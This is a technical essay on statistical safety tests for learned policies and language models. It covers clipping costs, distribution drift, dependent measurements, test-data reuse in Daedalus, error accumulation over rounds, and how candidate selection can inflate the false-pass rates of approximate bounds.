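A guaranteed test still exists despite the off-policy problems above, as long as returns and costs have a known range before weighting. It may need more trajectories than a team can practically collect.

By Bahadur and Savage's theorem, no formula can give a finite upper bound with guaranteed confidence on the average of a quantity that has no ceiling, unless it assumes something about the tail. Examples of such quantities are squared errors with normal noise and the raw output of a learned cost model. A team that wants a finite bound has to make an assumption about the tail, accept a bound that is only approximately right, or measure something else.

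Replacing an unbounded score with a bounded one is tempting because it takes one line of code. Any average cost splits into two parts:

average cost = average of min(cost, c) + average amount by which the cost exceeds c

Clipping costs at c lets the test guarantee a limit on the first part, the clipped average. The data can't limit the second part, the average excess above c, where the billion-point answer from the proof would appear. A test on clipped costs therefore guarantees nothing about the original average.

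This applies only to the top of the scale. Raising very low costs to a floor can only increase the average, so an upper bound on the new average also holds for the original one. Gaffke's upper bound doesn't need a floor. A team with a learned cost model only has to choose a ceiling.

How much clipping matters depends on what the costs measure. If they are in dollars, counting a $500,000 loss as $10,000 is a serious distortion, and a guarantee on the clipped average could mislead whoever relies on it. A learned cost model, by contrast, gets its scale from people's choices between pairs of answers, and nothing in that training makes a cost of 500 mean a hundred times as much harm as a cost of 5. The clipped average may then be as sensible a definition of harm as the raw one, provided the team fixes the clipping threshold c without looking at the safety data and describes the constraint as a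 limit on clipped costs.

Clipping also changes what training penalizes. Once an answer's cost reaches c, making the answer worse doesn't raise its clipped cost, so a candidate can meet the constraint with a few answers that are far worse than c suggests. A team concerned about this could add a second constraint on the share of answers whose cost exceeds some threshold. Because each answer is either above the threshold or not, the Clopper–Pearson bound gives a guarantee on that share without any ceiling on the cost, though it ignores how far above the threshold an answer is.

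A team that needs a limit on the original average can explicitly assume that the average squared cost is at most V, if it has outside reasons to believe this. The average excess over c is then at most V/(4c), which is 0.05 when V = 4 and c = 20. If the team lowers the limit for the clipped costs by 0.05, the δ guarantee holds for the original costs as long as the assumption about V is true.

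## Whether the bound is the weakest assumption in the test

Besides a known range, a guaranteed bound needs independent measurements from a source that stays the same between the test and the model's use. In their 2015 defence of approximate bounds, Thomas and colleagues wrote that if the environment changes over time, the false assumption of normality "may be minor in comparison" with the false assumption that the environment follows fixed rules. If so, switching to a guaranteed bound strengthens a part of the test that was already fairly sound.

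### How much drift matters

The argument is about relative size, so an example can test it. Suppose the limit is a harm rate of 1 percent, δ is 0.05, and a team tests 500 yes-or-no cases. The table gives the chance that the test passes a model whose harm rate in use is just above the limit.

| Harm rate | Clopper–Pearson (guaranteed) | Student's t (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 1% in the test and in use | 4% | 12% |
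| 0.5% in the test, doubling to just above 1% in use | 29% | 54% |

Drift raises the error rate more than the choice of bound does, so the 2015 remark is right about their relative sizes. Drift raises the guaranteed test's error rate from 4 to 29 percent, while switching to Student's t without drift raises it only to 12 percent. But drift is no reason to accept the extra error from Student's t, because the errors add up. With drift, Student's t passes almost twice as many models that turn out to be unsafe as Clopper–Pearson does, because it allows two harmful cases in a sample and Clopper–Pearson allows only one.

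The argument also applies only when there is drift. A team that tests on a random sample of this week's prompts and retests every week may have very little drift, and most of the remaining error then comes from the bound.

A better bound helps little, though, when the data have drifted a lot. In the running example, the model passes with both Gaffke's bound and Student's t. If users then start asking riskier questions and the average harm rises from 0.06 to 0.105, the model is unsafe whichever of the two the team used. Hoeffding's bound of 0.115 would have rejected the model, but only because its margin happened to be larger than the drift. With 50,000 answers, that margin shrinks to about 0.005, while the drift is still 0.045.

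A deliberate allowance works better and can be used with any bound. If the team has reason to think average harm will rise by at most 0.02 after the test, it can test against 0.08 instead of 0.10. The δ limit then covers the model in use as long as that judgement is right.

In *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, Giguere (2021) tested algorithms that had to avoid discriminating between students by sex. When the racial mix of the students changed after the model went into use, the guarantees of standard Seldonian algorithms failed under all five definitions of fairness that Giguere tried. Giguere also presented a more refined remedy.

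The same thing can happen with a language model. Suppose answers to medical questions have an average harm score of 0.15 and all other answers 0.05. If a tenth of the safety prompts are medical, the overall average is 0.06. If medical questions later make up 60 percent of the traffic, the average rises to 0.11, even though the model answers each kind of question as well as before. A team that expects the medical share to stay below 40 percent can bound each group's average separately, using δ/2 for each, and pass the model only if the two bounds, weighted 40 percent medical and 60 percent other, average to no more than the limit.

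Giguere's algorithms work whether the user knows the new proportions exactly or knows only limits on them. Each case has a version based on Hoeffding's inequality and another based on Student's t, so a team can protect against drift with either bound. The robust algorithms kept their guarantees after the proportions changed, but they were usually less accurate and needed more data. For one definition of fairness, the version with Student's t needed about as much data as the standard algorithms.

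Other kinds of drift are harder to describe. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) gives the example of an income classifier, trained on US state data from 2014, that becomes less accurate and less fair on data from 2018. The paper derives limits on how much unfairness can grow, but the user has to supply a limit on the shift. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) forecasts future performance from past data. Its safety test puts separate confidence intervals around the forecasts for the candidate and the existing policy, because the existing policy's performance drifts too, and gives each interval half of the error allowance. The method still assumes that past changes are a guide to later ones.

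Dependence between measurements is a separate problem that can occur without drift. Suppose the 500 scored answers come from 50 users with ten answers each, and scores from the same user have a correlation of 0.2. The sample mean then has 2.8 times the variance that the formulas assume. In the running example, a 95 percent bound from Student's t would be wrong about 16 percent of the time, and Gaffke's bound roughly 10 percent. The team can fix this by averaging each user's ten scores and treating the 50 averages as the measurements. This leaves fewer measurements but makes the independence assumption true.

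### Reusing test data

Some teams create dependence themselves by testing new candidates on old test data. Thomas and colleagues did so knowingly in 2015. Their algorithm Daedalus, named after the craftsman of Greek myth who told his son Icarus to be careful, improves a policy in rounds:

1. Collect a batch of trajectories with the policy that looks best among those that have passed so far. Put a fifth of the batch into the training data and the rest into the test data.
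2. Choose a candidate using the training data from all rounds, and run the safety test on the test data.
3. If the candidate passes and looks better than every earlier policy, add it to the list of passed policies and empty the test set. Then start again.

Working in rounds is attractive because each improved policy collects more informative data about even better ones. On Mountain Car, the approximate versions averaged about 0.6 out of 1 when 200 trajectories were processed all at once, and between 0.7 and 0.86 when the same number were collected in rounds.

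Emptying the test set protects the guarantee. The result of one test decides which policy collects the next batch, and that batch helps to choose the next candidate. The next candidate therefore depends on the old test data, so the algorithm must not test it on them. But on Mountain Car a batch had 50 trajectories, so emptying the test set would have left only 40 for the test after each improvement.

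The 2015 experiments used a variant, Daedalus2, that never empties the test set, so after ten batches it tests on 400 trajectories. But old test data then influence the choice of a candidate and also help to judge it, so the importance-weighted returns are no longer unbiased estimates of its performance. Thomas and colleagues compare this to forming a hypothesis from an experiment's data and then testing it on the same data. Daedalus2 also uses the test data to predict which policy on its list is best, which makes the candidate depend slightly more on the data used to test it.

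They accepted the bias because they thought it was small. Most of the influence passes through a single yes-or-no result, which carries little information about individual trajectories. Counting the possible results gives a rough idea of the size of the bias. After one earlier test, there are only two possible next candidates, one following a pass and one following a failure. If the old test data affected the choice of candidate only through that result, a guaranteed bound fails for each with probability at most δ, so the second test errs with probability at most 2δ. But this limit doubles with every further test. At δ = 0.05 it exceeds 1 after five earlier tests, and it doesn't cover Daedalus2's extra use of its test data.

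They also expected their guaranteed bound to be conservative enough to outweigh the bias, which was plausible. But they ran Daedalus2 with the BCa bootstrap too, and its error rate in their simulations was already close to 5 percent, which left no margin to offset a bias.

The same objection applies to newer guaranteed bounds. Gaffke's bound is useful because it removes most of the excess caution, so a team that uses it and keeps reusing test data has much less protection than Thomas and colleagues relied on. Strictly, reusing the data this way voids the guarantee with any bound.

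### Errors over many rounds

Even the original Daedalus limits the probability of error only for each round separately. The 2015 paper stated that the probability of accepting at least one unsafe policy over k rounds is at most min(1, 2δ). Thomas (2017) corrected this to min(1, kδ) in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, after Dohyun P. Kim pointed out the mistake.

The correction matters in practice because the Mountain Car plots run to 900 trajectories, or 18 rounds of 50. With δ = 0.05, the old formula gives a limit of 10 percent for the whole run, while the corrected one gives 90 percent. At 20 rounds the corrected limit reaches 100 percent and no longer constrains anything.

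The true probability is probably much lower. The corrected formula adds the error rates of all the rounds, and Thomas notes that it may not be tight. If the rounds were independent, the limit would be 1 − (1 − δ)^k, which is 60 percent after 18 rounds. Nobody had proved that this limit holds for Daedalus, because the rounds share training data.

A team can limit the error probability over the whole run by dividing δ among the rounds. If round j gets δ/(j(j + 1)), the total is at most δ, however many rounds there are. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) divides its allowed error probability in a similar way for programs that modify themselves. The earlier Gödel machine proposal would accept a change to its own code only with a formal proof that the change is an improvement. The 2025 version accepts a statistical test instead, and limits the probability of ever accepting a change that doesn't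 help. Its experiments are short, so they don't show how well that limit holds over a long series of changes.

The choice of bound matters more under a gradual budget. With an overall δ of 0.05, the tenth round gets about 0.00045, and the false-pass rates of Student's t are furthest from the requested rates at such small values. A team that corrects for repeated testing but keeps an approximate bound may therefore get much less protection than it budgeted for.

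Testing several candidates in the same round raises a similar problem. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) describes a method that prepares k candidates, from cautious to bold, and tests each on the same held-out data at level δ/k. Its bound uses a normal approximation. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5 percent of the time. Reusing the data causes no problem here because the candidates are fixed before the test and dividing δ by k corrects for their number.

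### Does the search work against the bound?

Splitting the data and accounting for the number of tests protect against lucky samples. They don't address a possible weakness of approximate bounds, which comes from how the algorithm finds its candidate.

How candidates are selected doesn't matter if the bound is guaranteed. With an approximate bound, the false-pass rate depends on the distribution of the candidate's harm scores, and can be 5 percent for one unsafe model and 37 percent for another. The overall rate is an average over the candidates submitted for testing, so it moves toward the worst case if selection tends to pick models for which the bound is unreliable.

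Such a preference is plausible because selection picks models that are predicted to pass the test. If a model's rare, severe harms are missing from the candidate data, its measured harm there has a low average and standard deviation, so the model looks very likely to pass.

For example, suppose the limit is an average harm of 0.01 and training can produce two kinds of model, both just above the limit:

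- "Mild" models score 0.02 on half of their answers and 0 on the rest.
- "Rare-harm" models score 1 on one answer in 100 and 0 on the rest.

On 100 candidate cases, Student's t would pass about 4 percent of the mild models and 37 percent of the rare-harm ones. If training produces equal numbers of both and submits one of those that look safe, about nine in ten submitted candidates are rare-harm models. Student's t then passes about 33 percent of the submitted candidates on 100 fresh safety cases, compared with about 20 percent without selection. With 500 safety cases, the rates are about 12 and 9 percent respectively. A guaranteed bound keeps the rate at or below 5 percent with or without selection.

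The effect is limited because the rate can't rise above that of the worst available model, and because selection favors a harmful model only when its harms don't appear in the candidate data. A severe harm that does appear there raises both the average and the standard deviation, so the search moves away from that model. The preference should therefore be strongest when there is little candidate data, as in the 2015 algorithm, which trains on a fifth of its data. It should be weak in the experiment in which Chittepu and colleagues trained on 18 times as many samples as they tested on.

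The closest evidence concerns rewards instead of harms. In *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill showed that picking the policy with the highest estimate can favor a worse one, even when each estimate is unbiased. In one of their examples, a program moves along a chain of ten states. Going left earns 1 and returns it to the start, while going right earns nothing until the last state, where each further step earns 10. They compared a short-sighted policy that almost always goes left with a much better one that almost always goes right, using 1,000 trajectories recorded from a policy that chose at random. Ordinary importance sampling gave the worse policy the higher estimate about 60 percent of the time, and weighted importance sampling did so about 95 percent of the time. The random policy rarely reached the end of the chain, so the records usually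 contained too little of the reward that the better policy would earn.

Reversing the sign gives the case that matters for safety. Suppose one model does mild harm on every answer, and another does slightly more harm on average, but all of it in rare cases. A small sample will usually favor the second model. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) reports a related effect in ordinary prediction problems, where skewed error estimates led to poor choices of model settings on small samples.

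Neither paper ran a separate safety test after the selection, so neither measured false passes. No published experiment seems to have done so. The claim that search pushes an approximate test toward its worst error rates is an inference from how selection works.

A simulation could test this inference fairly easily. It would use a family of models that differ in how concentrated their harm is but are all equally useful and slightly over the limit, so that every pass is a false pass. Some runs would use the complete algorithm, and control runs would test a model drawn at random from the same family. Both would use Student's t, BCa and a guaranteed bound such as Gaffke's. With 10,000 runs per setting, the standard error of a 10 percent false-pass rate is 0.3 percentage points, small enough to detect the differences in the example above. If the inference is right, Student's t and BCa would pass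 more models in the runs with search than in the control runs, and the gap would shrink as the candidate data grew. If the false-pass rates were the same with and without search, error rates measured on typical models would be a fair guide to those of a complete algorithm.

The guarantee in *Conformal Policy Control* also covers the choice of policy. The method starts with an old policy known to be safe and a new, optimized one. It caps how much more likely the new policy can make any action than the old one did, and raises the cap step by step as long as a cautious estimate of the expected loss stays within a limit α. The resulting policy lies between the old and the new one, so the method can return a restrained version of a model that a safety test would reject.

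But its guarantee is an average over the data sets that the team might have collected. The expected loss is at most α, plus a term that is small if replacing one data point hardly changes the cap. With α = 0.10, a method could return a policy with a loss of 0.05 from 90 percent of data sets and 0.55 from the other 10 percent, which a safety test with δ = 0.05 and a limit of 0.10 would not allow. The guarantee also requires the mix of incoming cases to stay stable, so drift is still a problem.
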